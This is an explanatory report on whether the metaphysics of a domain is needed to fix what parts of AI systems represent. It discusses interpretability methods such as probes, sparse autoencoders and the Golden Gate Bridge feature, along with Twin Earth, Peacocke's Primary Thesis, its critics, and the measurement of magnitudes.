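# Whether domain metaphysics is needed to fix the content of AI systems' internal representations

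## What it means to say that part of a model represents something

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, pass numbers through many layers of simple units. Training automatically adjusts a very large number of connection strengths between these units until the outputs are good enough, and the finished network comes with no description of what happens between input and output. The research field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply one.

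AI researchers often report that some part of a network represents something, such as the length of a line of text, the truth of a sentence, or the position of a piece on a game board. Philosophers have argued for decades about the same kind of claim about brains and words. They disagree about what makes something represent length, for example, and not something else. One answer brings in metaphysics, which here means an account of what makes the objects, properties and relations of a domain the ones they are. For length, such an account would explain what it is for one thing to be longer than another. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that a theory of meaning or content always involves the metaphysics of what is represented. Others think that the system's workings or its training history are enough to determine what it represents, and some doubt that there is a deep fact to explain.

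### How researchers look inside a network

When a network processes an input, each unit (or "neuron") in a layer takes a numerical value, its activation. A layer of a thousand neurons therefore produces a thousand numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers turned to studying directions and other geometric structures because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

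Researchers commonly look for representations by training a probe on a network's activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations carry information about that property, but the network may not use that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require.

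A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into pieces without researchers having to choose the properties beforehand. It approximates each list of activations x by a sum, x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present. A penalty during training keeps almost all of these numbers at zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the inputs that make a particular f large and give that f a label.

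In an intervention, a researcher deletes, replaces or amplifies some of a network's activations while it is running and observes the effect on the output. If the output changes, the altered part matters causally. But Hu and colleagues point out that the same effect can fit several accounts of what that part does.

A well-known example combines the last two methods. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million units on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 of the units were active on any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Nearly all the passages that most strongly activated unit 31164353 mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The unit also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text. The researchers then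 amplified the unit and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude would normally reply that it had none, but Anthropic reported that it now replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The model is now out of date, but the case is simple and well documented.

### Vehicle and content

The bridge result involves a pattern of numbers in a computer and a large steel structure in California. Philosophers call the internal item that does the representing the "vehicle", and the object, property, relation or state of affairs that it represents the "content". A blue line on a map is a vehicle, and the river it represents is its content.

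Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for the part of a model that represents something and for what it represents. Templeton and colleagues introduce features as meaningful concepts that a network represents by means of directions, but a little later they use the word for the units of the autoencoder. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" could therefore mean unit 31164353 or what that unit represents. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of the same double use from two influential earlier papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neural networks consist of features, but also that neurons recognise "dog related features", which are presumably features of dogs. In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word for things like the colour red, but also apply it to directions in activation space.

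Some recent work distinguishes concepts from features more carefully. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and causally affects its expression. A feature in this sense is a vehicle, the structure that carries the content.

The distinction between vehicle and content matters because a researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two lines of research. Researchers studying content want to know, for instance, whether a language model has information about causes in the world or only about how words are distributed in text, while those studying vehicles want to know whether the carriers are neurons, directions or something else.

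Even in the bridge case, there is room for doubt about which part does the representing and what it represents. The autoencoder unit belongs to a network that the researchers built afterwards, so Claude cannot have used it to answer questions. The matching direction in Claude's activation space is a better candidate. Its content might be the bridge, any mention of the bridge in text, or something vaguer about famous landmarks.

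### What a theory of content has to deliver

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" assigns a content to a vehicle. A complete list of such labels would be very useful, but like a dictionary, it would give meanings without explaining how anything came to have them. A theory of content is meant to supply that explanation. According to Williams and colleagues, it has to explain what makes a given representation represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. They list the vehicle's relations to inputs, behaviour, training examples and other vehicles as possible answers.

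In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal encoding of the data. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes the most permissive version of this idea, in which an internal state r represents x if r depends statistically on x and the dependence is not a fluke. This definition is adequate for much engineering work, but it has two serious defects as a theory of content.

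Correlation alone does not single out one content. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects in the world, and with a small element of some surface texture. If representing something only requires correlating with it, the cell represents all three.

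A measure of information also cannot identify mistakes. Suppose someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup that stands on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresented the cup's position. But, as Baker and colleagues observe, the visual state carries as much information about the scene as it did without the glasses, so measuring that information cannot reveal the error.

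The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed how these two defects are connected. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) presents his argument with a brain state that dogs normally cause, but that a horse sets off one dark evening. We want to say that the state represents a dog and is wrong this time. But the state also correlates with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if that is its content, the horse did not produce an error. Widening the content in this way can turn any apparent mistake into a success. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or". A theory of content therefore has to give each vehicle a determinate content that allows for error.

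The bridge direction raises this problem. Templeton and colleagues report that its weaker activations include similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. A weak response to another bridge could be a small error, a correct report of "somewhat like the Golden Gate Bridge", or a sign that the content was always broader than the label. The activations are the same on each reading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on their paper, objects that most of the time when this direction is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming a direction after its strongest examples gives false security. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't settle what the right label would be, because a critic who counts the weak activations as evidence about content is also relying on some view of what fixes that content.

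### Twin Earth, and content that depends on surroundings

A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam persuaded many people that looking inside a system is not enough to determine what its parts represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the standard version, in which a planet called Twin Earth matches Earth in every detail except one. The liquid in its lakes and rain looks and tastes like water but is a substance with a different microstructure, abbreviated XYZ. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows the relevant chemistry. A man on Earth, Oscar, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, and both use the word "water".

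Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his twin's refers to XYZ, even though the two men are the same inside. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or talked about H₂O, so it's hard to see how he could be referring to it. Other philosophers, including Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge, extended the argument from words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, and Twin Oscar has a belief that plays the same part in his mental life but is about XYZ.

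The twins in the story could not be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam had other examples without this flaw, such as one in which aluminium and molybdenum are swapped.

The case illustrates the difference between narrow and wide (or "broad") content. A system's intrinsic properties completely determine its narrow content, so any exact duplicate must share it. Wide content depends partly on the system's surroundings, which can be social as well as physical. Burge imagined a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. Burge argued that if the same man had lived in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, his belief would have had a different content and might have been true.

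Not everyone accepts the verdicts. Gabriel Segal points to ideas such as phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly thought escaped from burning things. No real kind in the environment could have contributed to the content of this idea, yet people reasoned with it and acted on it. Segal therefore suspects that narrow content explains how people reason and act in other cases too. Many philosophers prefer a compromise in which thoughts have both wide and narrow contents.

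The story carries over easily to neural networks. Suppose someone trains a language model on everything printed on Earth by 1750, and someone else trains another on Twin Earth's books, which are identical character for character, using the same code and random numbers. The two trained models have identical parameters. If the models have wide contents at all, a direction that is active on the word "water" may represent H₂O in one and XYZ in the other. No probe, autoencoder or intervention would reveal the difference.

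### Three claims about metaphysics and content

"Content depends on metaphysics" can mean at least three things, which need separating before anyone can assess the answer to the title question. The division and the names are this report's own.

- The **dependence claim**: what a state represents could be different if the domain were different, while the system stayed the same inside.
- The **explanation claim**: an account of what fixes the content of a state must cite what makes the represented things the things they are.
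- The **knowledge claim**: an interpreter must already have a true metaphysics of the domain in order to say what a state represents.

If Putnam is right about Twin Earth, the dependence claim is true of words like "water". Change the liquid in the lakes, leave Oscar alone, and his word refers to something else. (Burge's case is different. There the diseases stay the same and only the community's use of a word changes, so content can be wide without depending on the domain.)

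The explanation claim does not follow from the dependence claim. On a deliberately crude theory, a word refers to whatever kind of stuff has mostly prompted people to use it. This theory implies that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his twin's refers to XYZ, so it respects the dependence claim. But the theory is stated only in terms of words, people and causes. We need to mention hydrogen and oxygen only when we apply it to a particular planet. Similarly, the rule "the prize goes to the fastest runner" picks out a person without containing her name.

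A defender of the explanation claim has a good reply, which is to ask what "kind of stuff" means. On Putnam's picture, samples belong to one natural kind because they share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if some of the stuff people called "water" had turned out to be H₂O and the rest XYZ, the word would have covered both. So the crude theory may have relied on the metaphysics of kinds all along, through its use of the word "kind". But showing that it did takes a further argument about kinds, because the difference in what the twins refer to is not enough to establish it.

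The knowledge claim is less plausible. An Englishman in 1750 who reported that Oscar meant water by "water" would have been right, even though he had no idea what water was made of. On Twin Earth, his ignorance would have led him to give the same report about Twin Oscar, and he would have been wrong. So a better account of the domain can help an interpreter avoid mistakes, but some correct interpretation is possible without it. The explanation claim, even if true, would not imply the knowledge claim, because facts that nobody has discovered can still help to fix what a word refers to.

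The positions ahead divide mainly over the explanation claim. Peacocke holds that the metaphysics of a domain is always either prior to contents about that domain or equally basic. Others hold that content comes from a state's functional role, meaning its causes, effects and inferential links within the system, or from a structural match between internal states and things outside. Another view adds that states tend to refer to the more natural candidate properties, those that mark real similarities between things. In teleosemantics, content depends on what evolution or training selected a state to do, and this history determines what counts as success or error. On the most deflationary view, the scientific theory describes only the computation, and content is a gloss that researchers add for their own purposes.

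## Peacocke's thesis that meaning is never prior to metaphysics

In *The Primacy of Metaphysics* (2019), Christopher Peacocke, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues that the metaphysics of any domain is either more basic than meanings and contents about that domain, or equally basic. On his view, we can never explain how people think and talk about the things in a domain before explaining what those things are.

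### The Primary Thesis

Peacocke's central claim, which he calls the Primary Thesis, is that the metaphysics of a domain is involved in explaining the nature of the meanings of sentences about that domain. He extends the claim to "intentional contents", which are ways of representing things in thought or perception.

Peacocke uses "the metaphysics of a domain" to mean a true theory of what makes the domain's objects, properties and relations the ones they are. Because the theory must be true, it may differ from what anyone currently believes. If every philosopher and physicist is mistaken about what time is, the metaphysics of time is a theory that none of them accepts.

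Peacocke's Primary Thesis is a claim about what a theory of content must include. The theory he wants would explain what it is to understand a word such as "length", or to perceive something as long, and not just list meanings.

Two things can each be involved in explaining the other, so saying that one is "involved in" explaining the other doesn't establish which is more basic. Peacocke therefore uses the stricter notion of explanatory priority. In *What is involved in the primacy of metaphysics?* (2020), a reply to critics, he defines A as prior to B when the correct account of what individuates B mentions A, but the correct account of what individuates A does not mention B. What individuates a thing is what makes it the thing it is.

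A tree, for example, is prior to its shadow, because we can't say what makes something the shadow of that tree without mentioning the tree, but we can say what makes the tree the tree it is without mentioning its shadow. This priority doesn't depend on the order in which people find things out, since someone might notice the shadow first. Peacocke also says that his project does not involve explaining why individuating conditions are as they are, which he thinks is impossible.

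### Three orders of explanation

The definition allows for three views about any domain. On a metaphysics-first view, an account of contents about the domain has to mention what the things in it are, but an account of those things does not have to mention contents. Peacocke defends metaphysics-first views of time, numbers, the subjects of experience, and magnitudes such as length, and he has since published a metaphysics-first treatment of morality.

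On a no-priority view, an account of what something is has to mention how we represent it, and an account of how we represent it has to mention what it is. Loudness is a plausible case. If a very low note and a note in the middle of the piano have the same physical intensity, the low note sounds quieter, because human ears are less sensitive to low frequencies. Physical intensity therefore doesn't determine which sounds are equally loud, and an account of loudness has to mention how sounds seem to a hearer. But an account of what it is to hear a sound as loud has to mention loudness too, so neither is prior. Peacocke accepts the no-priority view for some such properties. For example, he thinks the idea of a thing's being hot involves the idea of its feeling hot.

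On a meaning-first view, we can explain contents about a domain without mentioning what the things in it are, and the metaphysics of the domain then follows from that explanation. Peacocke argues that no domain works like this. Michael Dummett, one of the most influential British philosophers of the last century, spent decades on a meaning-first programme.

### Dummett's route from meaning to metaphysics

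*Seeking the logical basis of metaphysics* (Diamond, 2015) reports that Dummett was already arguing in 1973 that the dispute between realism and idealism is the fundamental metaphysical issue, and that philosophers could resolve it by finding the central concept of a theory of meaning. According to *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?* (Gaifman, 1996), Dummett wanted to settle disputes about the external world, numbers, morality and the past by treating them as problems about how our words get their meanings. On this strategy, a successful theory of meaning would show which semantics a part of language needs, the semantics would determine which logic is correct there, and the logic would settle the metaphysical question.

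Dummett requires that anyone who understands a statement be able to show it, by recognising the circumstances that would make the statement true or false. For example, we can test whether "1,009 is prime" is true by trying to divide 1,009 by each whole number from 2 to 1,008, and a person who knows how to do that can show that they understand "prime".

By contrast, checking numbers one at a time would never tell us whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Dummett concludes that we are not entitled to assume that every statement of this kind is true or false whether or not anyone can prove it. He therefore thinks we should reason about numbers with intuitionistic logic, which does not include the general principle that either a statement or its negation holds. His requirement on understanding thus leads to a form of antirealism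 about numbers.

Gaifman admires Dummett's analyses but rejects his strategy. He argues that the requirement on understanding is biased towards antirealism from the start. A realist can say that grasping a statement is different from being able to check it, and only someone who had already taken a metaphysical position would insist otherwise.

He also argues that intuitionists fail their own test. They treat "2^(2¹⁰⁰) + 1 is prime" as definitely true or false because checking it takes a finite number of steps. But the number has more than 10²⁹ digits, so nobody could ever carry out those steps. Saying that we could do it "in principle" only means that the number of steps is finite. So intuitionists rely on an understanding of finiteness that doesn't come from anyone's ability to check things.

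If this is right, Dummett's theory of meaning already relied on metaphysical assumptions before he drew any metaphysical conclusions from it. That fits the Primary Thesis well. But Gaifman also thinks that a theory of language with more modest aims, such as Noam Chomsky's linguistics, can be neutral about metaphysics. Peacocke need not disagree, because a grammar of English is not meant to explain what makes the word "length" mean length.

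Robert Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism*, takes a different meaning-first route, treating inference rather than representation as the basic concept of semantics. On his view, a sentence has content because people can offer it as a reason for other claims and can be asked for reasons for it. He starts from the practice of a community whose members approve of some moves in an argument and penalise others. He introduces reference, the relation between words and the things they are about, only later. If he can complete the first stage without describing those things, content will not depend on their metaphysics in the way Peacocke says.

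### The argument from relations

In his main argument for the Primary Thesis, Peacocke moves directly from the first step below to the third. The second step states the connection he leaves implicit.

1. Which relations a thinker can stand in to a thing depends on what that thing is.
2. Having a thought or perception about a thing consists partly in standing in some relation to it.
3. So what the thing is constrains the theory of thoughts and perceptions about it.

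To say what relation lets people think about a tree, a number or a past storm, we first have to know something about that kind of thing. A tree reflects light into people's eyes, so they can see it and think "that tree is dying". The number seven has no effects on anyone, so if people can think about it, they must do so through some relation that does not require contact. Last week's thunderstorm is over, so a person who thinks about it today has to rely on memory, other people's reports or the damage it left behind.

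The first step is hard to deny. The second is more controversial, because it presupposes that a real relation between thoughts and things helps make the thoughts what they are. The conclusion may also be weaker than the Primary Thesis, depending on what "constrains" means.

### Spurious concepts

The last chapter of *The Primacy of Metaphysics* applies the same idea to concepts that seem to make sense but don't. Peacocke calls a concept spurious if no theory could explain how a thinker would have to be related to the supposed thing to think about it. His example is absolute space.

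Isaac Newton believed that space exists independently of the bodies in it, and that its locations stay the same over time. If so, a parked car has a true speed through space, in addition to its speed relative to the road or the sun. Suppose that the passenger of a windowless spaceship, drifting with its engines off, points at the tip of her nose and names that location "Spot". If the ship is at rest in absolute space, her nose is still at Spot a minute later. If the ship is moving through it at ten kilometres per second, Spot is by then six hundred kilometres behind her.

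According to Newton's mechanics, everything on board happens the same way in both cases. Nothing the passenger sees, remembers or does connects the name "Spot" with one lasting location rather than countless others. Newton could point out that some motions have detectable effects, as when water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket. But to keep track of Spot, we would also need to detect steady motion in a straight line, which has no such effect.

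This resembles verificationism, the view of some early twentieth-century philosophers that a statement is meaningless if no possible observation bears on its truth. Peacocke first set out his alternative in 1988 and called it "post-verificationist". The two tests can give different results. For example, no observation that anyone could make now would tell us how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died. That is awkward for a strict verificationist, but a claim about the number seems to pass Peacocke's test, because hairs, heads and deaths are all things that people can perceive and think about.

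Concepts that merely fail to apply to anything are a further case. The chemists who believed in phlogiston were wrong about fires, but they could say how they would have been related to phlogiston if they had been right, since it would have been the stuff leaving the fires they were watching. For Spot, there is no intelligible account of what being right would have taken.

The test's weakness is that a philosopher applying it has to show that no suitable relation exists, not just that nobody has found one. The absolute space case is persuasive because the symmetry in Newton's laws rules out so many candidates at once. Few other concepts have such a strong proof, and without one, a verdict of "spurious" may only reflect a narrow view of which relations count. Gaifman similarly complained that Dummett's condition on understanding decided the metaphysical question only because Dummett had chosen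 a strict one.

### Involvement, dependence and priority

Sosa (2022), reviewing *The Primacy of Metaphysics* in *Mind*, doubts that the argument from relations shows that meaning-first views are false. Sosa finds the Primary Thesis plausible but points out that involvement can be mutual. One thing is involved in the account of another if we can't give that account without mentioning it, and two things may each be involved in the account of the other.

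Sosa distinguishes two principles about relations. The modest one, which is the first step of Peacocke's argument, is that the relations a thing can enter into depend on its nature. The stronger one is that whenever something stands in a relation to a thing, it does so because of what the thing is like independently of the relation. Sosa thinks the modest principle does not establish priority and the stronger one is much less plausible.

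Money shows why. Shopkeepers stand in a relation to banknotes by accepting them as payment, but this acceptance is part of what makes the notes money. So the notes' nature as money is not prior to the shopkeepers' relation to them.

Peacocke's definition of priority, published before Sosa's review, helps him here. A meaning-first view requires an account of contents that doesn't mention the nature of the things they are about. If every account of contents has to mention it, then no meaning-first view is correct, even if the metaphysics also has to mention contents. Cases where each has to mention the other count as no-priority, which Peacocke already allows, so he doesn't need Sosa's stronger principle.

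However, Peacocke needs his argument to show what an account of content must mention, and "constrains" might only mean that contents depend on what things are. An account of content need not mention everything that contents depend on. For example, which key opens a front door depends on the exact heights of the pins in the lock, but a locksmith can explain how keys work in general without giving those heights for any particular lock. Similarly, the crude causal theory in the previous section let reference depend on what is out there, but mentioned only words, people and causes.

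Peacocke's best reply is to press the comparison with locks. The locksmith's explanation leaves out the details of particular locks, but it mentions pins, so it would be useless for a combination lock, which has wheels and no key. A statement that covered both ("you open a lock by doing whatever fits it") would explain little. Likewise, a theory that appeals to causes may work for trees and water, but it can't work for numbers, which cause nothing. If different domains need different relations, an adequate theory of content has to explain why a given relation suits a given domain, and it is hard to see how it could do so without an account of what the things in that domain are.

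The case for the Primary Thesis therefore depends heavily on whether one relation works for every domain. If one did, a theorist could state it once and leave the metaphysics of each domain to other people. Peacocke's short argument does not rule this out, so much of the support for the thesis has to come from his detailed treatments of particular domains.

Sosa also suggests that whether metaphysics or meaning comes first may depend on the kind of explanation we want. We might use the metaphysics of a domain to show how its elements are suited to being represented as we represent them. Or we might use our ways of representing the elements to make sense of their metaphysics. For example, a philosopher could try to work out what numbers are by studying how people count.

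Peacocke can accept this if the second kind of explanation is only a method of discovery, since his definition concerns what makes things what they are, not how we learn about them. The suggestion is a bigger problem for him if our ways of counting are supposed to make numbers what they are. But that would be a disagreement about numbers in particular, and the two sides would have to settle it by examining numbers.

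### Theories of meaning as use

Peacocke's 2020 paper replies to Paul Horwich, Mark Johnston and Øystein Linnebo in a *Philosophical Studies* symposium on the book. Horwich is a leading defender of the view that words get their meanings from how people use them. *Naturalism, deflationism and the relative priority of language and metaphysics* (Horwich, 2013) contrasts such theories with the mainstream approach, which explains meaning in terms of truth.

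*Horwich on meaning and use* (Katzav, 2004) summarises Horwich's version of the use theory, on which the meaning of a word consists in a disposition to accept, in some circumstances, sentences that contain it. For example, people who understand "and" are disposed to accept "it is cold and it is wet" when they accept both "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to accept each of the shorter sentences when they accept the longer one. On a use theory, these dispositions are all there is to the meaning of "and", so we don't have to find an object or property for the word to stand for.

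In *Reflections on Meaning*, Horwich rejects the idea that truth and reference are substantial notions that could explain why words mean what they do. He does not deny that "London" refers to London, but on his view the relation between the word and the city is not part of what gives the word its meaning. If he is right, Peacocke's argument fails at its second step.

Peacocke replies that use theories are consistent with his book if they essentially involve a reference relation, and inconsistent with it otherwise. This clarifies what they disagree about, but it isn't an argument against Horwich, who would agree that his theory doesn't essentially involve a reference relation and is therefore inconsistent with the book.

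One argument uses an example from the philosopher Arthur Prior, who invented a word, "tonk", with two rules of use. From any sentence A, you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", you may infer B. Anyone who followed these rules could get from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese", and from there to "the moon is cheese". The rules are clear, but "tonk" doesn't seem to have a meaning. Someone who explains meaning in terms of reference can easily say why. No way of combining the truth or falsity of two sentences would make both rules reliable, so there is nothing for "tonk" to stand for.

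Use theorists reply that rules confer meaning only if they fit together properly, and that adding a new word should not let people derive new conclusions in their old vocabulary. These requirements also exclude "tonk", without any appeal to reference. The example shows that some patterns of use don't confer a meaning, but it doesn't show that what they lack is a relation to the world.

Words like "red" may be more helpful to Peacocke. A use theorist might say that people who understand "red" are disposed to accept "that is red" when they are looking at a red surface in good light. The theorist has to mention red surfaces to describe the circumstances in which people accept the sentence. If we then ask what makes all those surfaces red, we are doing the metaphysics of colour. So even a theory in which reference explains nothing can bring in the domain when the theorist describes the circumstances.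 Peacocke could say that this is a reference relation under another name. Horwich could avoid the result by describing the circumstances in terms of the speaker's experiences or brain states, but he would then have to explain how "red" comes to be about surfaces.

Katzav raises a separate problem for Horwich, who wants meanings to explain why people use words as they do. Katzav argues that dispositions to accept sentences can't explain this. For example, if someone asks why Maria accepts "that is red" when she looks at a tomato, it isn't very informative to answer that she is disposed to accept it when she looks at things like tomatoes. Use theories therefore face difficulties of their own, though this objection doesn't prove that reference is needed.

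### How much room for no-priority?

Linnebo finds the argument from relations compelling. He thinks the more pressing question is how often metaphysics is strictly prior to meaning, and he expects no-priority views to be right in more cases than Peacocke does. His doubts are mainly about numbers and other abstract objects. Knowing what it is for there to be one apple on the table does not seem to be enough for thinking about the number one as an object, and Linnebo asks how Peacocke proposes to get from the first to the second.

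Peacocke answers complaints of this sort, which go back to the logician Gottlob Frege, by distinguishing the project of defining an expression such as "the number one" from that of saying what makes the number one the thing it is. He argues that the complaints disappear once we stop expecting an account of the number to also define the words. However, Linnebo asked what it takes to think of the number, which is not exactly either project.

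Johnston objects to the book's account of the subjects of experience. He worries about "personites", which are stretches of a person's life, such as you from your tenth birthday to your twentieth. If an account counts personites as subjects, every person shares a body with an enormous number of other subjects. Peacocke replies that his account does not count them as subjects, partly because the conditions under which something comes into existence are distinct from its nature. Even if Johnston were right, his objection would damage only Peacocke's metaphysics of persons, because the Primary Thesis doesn't depend on any particular theory of what persons are.

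John McDowell, another contemporary of Dummett's at Oxford, takes a more radical view. Peacocke classes him as a no-priority theorist, but McDowell's reasons conflict with both of the other camps. He denies that anyone can explain what it is to think something without already using the idea that thoughts have content. A fire warms a teapot and a hand by the same physical process, but only the owner of the hand feels anything. However detailed our description of the heat flow, it will apply equally well to the teapot. If McDowell is right, the metaphysics of heat will never yield an account of feeling it, and a similar problem may arise for seeing that one stick is longer than another.

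This challenges anyone who hopes to explain content in terms of things that have no content, including most philosophers who appeal to causes, structure or evolutionary history. But it threatens the Primary Thesis less than it threatens metaphysics-first views. McDowell can agree that we have to mention what heat is when we explain what feeling heat is. He denies only that we could complete the explanation from there.

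### What the thesis amounts to, and whether it covers networks

Peacocke's Primary Thesis is the explanation claim from the previous section, which says that an account of what fixes a state's content must cite what makes the represented things what they are. His argument from relations supports the dependence claim more directly, because it starts from the fact that the relations a thinker can have to a thing vary with what the thing is. To get from dependence to explanation, he also needs the point that different domains require different relations.

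Peacocke defines the metaphysics of a domain as a true theory, whether or not anyone knows it, so the knowledge claim is not part of his thesis. A philosopher would need to know what time is to give a complete theory of content for thoughts about time. But someone can report that a friend is thinking about the time without giving or needing a theory of content.

Peacocke has not applied any of this to artificial intelligence in print, so applying it to trained neural networks extends his view. His *Curriculum Vitae* (16 August 2026) lists ten books and more than a hundred papers, none with a title that mentions AI systems. He has, however, written about content in computational theories of the mind since the 1980s, including a 1999 response to Frances Egan, who holds that content is only a gloss on the computation.

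Peacocke's thesis extends fairly naturally to AI systems. He applies his account of perceiving magnitudes to animals as well as people, so he does not restrict content to creatures that can speak or reflect. The first step of his argument also carries over easily, because whether something is a bridge, a number or a past event affects which relations a network can have to it, just as it does for a person.

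The trouble starts with the second step. If a direction in a network's activation space represents the Golden Gate Bridge, then on Peacocke's view some relation between the direction and the bridge must help to give the direction that content. The obvious candidate is a causal chain in which people saw the bridge and wrote about it, and training adjusted the network's connections to fit what they wrote. But the same chain also connects the direction to the writers, their sentences and the photographs some of them were looking at, so we would still need a reason to pick out the bridge. The problem looks easier when a network represents something about its own input, such as the length of a line of text, because the connection doesn't run through a long chain of other people.

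## Magnitudes, space and number as test cases

Peacocke (2014) writes in *Magnitudes* that a metaphysics-first view is never fully convincing until someone works it out for particular domains. His most detailed case is magnitudes, such as lengths, durations and masses. They are also a good test for claims about AI systems, because researchers have closely studied how language models track places, dates, numbers and line lengths in text.

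### Why a length is not a class of long things

A flagpole casts a shadow of a certain length because the pole has a certain height. Peacocke takes explanations like this at face value and concludes that heights are real. Many objects can share a particular height, which belongs to a type of magnitude, in this case height.

Some philosophers have tried to replace magnitudes with classes of objects. On this proposal, the height of ten metres is just the class of everything ten metres high. Peacocke objects that this class includes fences and watchtowers that have nothing to do with the shadow. If one of those fences had been lower, the class would have had different members, but the explanation of the shadow would have been the same. Classes also fail to separate magnitudes that happen to go together. Suppose everything with a certain mass also had a certain electric charge, and vice versa.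 There would be only one class, but explaining an event by the mass would still differ from explaining it by the charge.

*The Primacy of Metaphysics* also argues that being one metre long is not the same as belonging to the class of things that are actually one metre long. A rod that is one metre long could have been longer, but the class could not have had different members. This version of the argument doesn't work for every magnitude, because three particular coins could not have been those same coins without being three in number.

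Another proposal is that "ten metres high" means "ten times as long as the standard metre rod in Paris". But a ten-metre flagpole would have cast the same shadow if someone had filed down the rod. Although the rod helps us say which height we are talking about, it plays no part in what the height explains.

### Measurement and ratios

If lengths are not numbers, we need to explain why numbers measure them so well. The philosopher Patrick Suppes's answer starts from an order and a way of adding. For lengths, a ≼ b means that a is no greater than b, and a ⊕ b is the length we get by laying a and b end to end.

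Under Suppes's axioms, roughly, the order is transitive, it doesn't matter how we group lengths when we add them, and adding the same length to both sides of a comparison preserves it. If a is greater than b, some further length makes up the difference. A sum is always greater than either of its parts, and enough copies of any length will together match or exceed any other. Magnitudes that satisfy these axioms are "extensive" in Peacocke's sense.

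The representation theorem says that whenever the axioms hold, there is a function f that gives every length a positive real number, such that:

- a ≼ b exactly when f(a) ≤ f(b)
- f(a ⊕ b) = f(a) + f(b)

Any other function g that meets these conditions is f multiplied by a positive constant c. Switching from metres to centimetres, for example, makes c equal to 100. Since c cancels when we divide, g(a)/g(b) = f(a)/f(b). The number we give to a table's length therefore depends on our unit, but a table that is twice as long as a stool in one unit is twice as long in every unit.

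Suppes applied his axioms to physical objects. Peacocke applies them to the magnitudes themselves, so the theorem describes lengths rather than what happens when someone uses a ruler. He also borrows a definition of ratios from the logician Dana Scott, who was developing an ancient Greek idea. Two ratios, a:b and c:d, are different if some whole numbers m and n separate them, meaning that m copies of a fall short of n copies of b but m copies of c do not fall short of n copies of d, or the reverse. If no whole numbers separate them, the ratios are the same. For instance, 13 and 8 separate 4:7 from 5:8, because 13 × 4 = 52 is less than 8 × 7 = 56, but 13 × 5 = 65 is more than 8 × 8 = 64.

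This definition uses only whole numbers and repeated addition, so it explains ratios without relying on the real numbers. It also lets Peacocke restate physical laws without units. For example, the ratio of any two forces is the ratio of the masses times the ratio of the accelerations. This avoids multiplying a mass by an acceleration, which we can't literally do.

Not everything we measure has this structure. The year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 in any interesting sense, because the starting point of the calendar is a convention. Only the gaps between dates have ratios. A century, for example, is ten times as long as a decade.

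### Representing magnitudes by magnitudes

Peacocke uses this account to explain why we see how long a shelf is without seeing its length in centimetres or inches. A carpenter may know at a glance that the shelf is 90 centimetres long, but she sees the same length as everyone else and has an extra ability to put a number to it. He holds that the length itself involves no unit, and that it causes the experience, which represents it as it is. If lengths were relations to a metal rod, we would have to explain how the visual system leaves the rod out of the experience.

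He does not think that a perceptual state represents a length just because the length caused it. Following Tyler Burge, he suggests that perceivers also need constancies, which let them see a length as the same under different conditions. A door, for example, looks the same height as you walk towards it, even though its image on your retina grows.

Some representations share the structure of what they represent. In *Extensive Magnitudes*, Marshall (2023) summarises Peacocke's view of analogue representation as the representation of magnitudes by magnitudes. In a mercury thermometer, the height of the mercury represents the temperature, and similar heights represent similar temperatures. The numerals on a digital thermometer don't work like this, since "19" does not look more like "20" than like "10". Peacocke expects the mapping to preserve closeness whenever one magnitude represents another.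 He also thinks such a mapping explains how a brain could compute by combining some internal magnitudes to produce others.

Brad Thompson and David Chalmers doubt that we perceive magnitudes. If everything, including you, doubled in size overnight, it seems that everything would still look the same to you, even thirty years later. If so, you can't tell how long things are from how they look. Peacocke replies that the laws of nature rule this scenario out. Signals in your brain would have twice as far to travel, some neurons would change their ratio of mass to volume, and the brain would gradually stop working as it did before. He accepts that everything could always have been twice as large in a world with different laws or different brains, but he thinks people there would correctly perceive the larger lengths. So he accepts the dependence claim for magnitudes.

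### Numbers and how they apply

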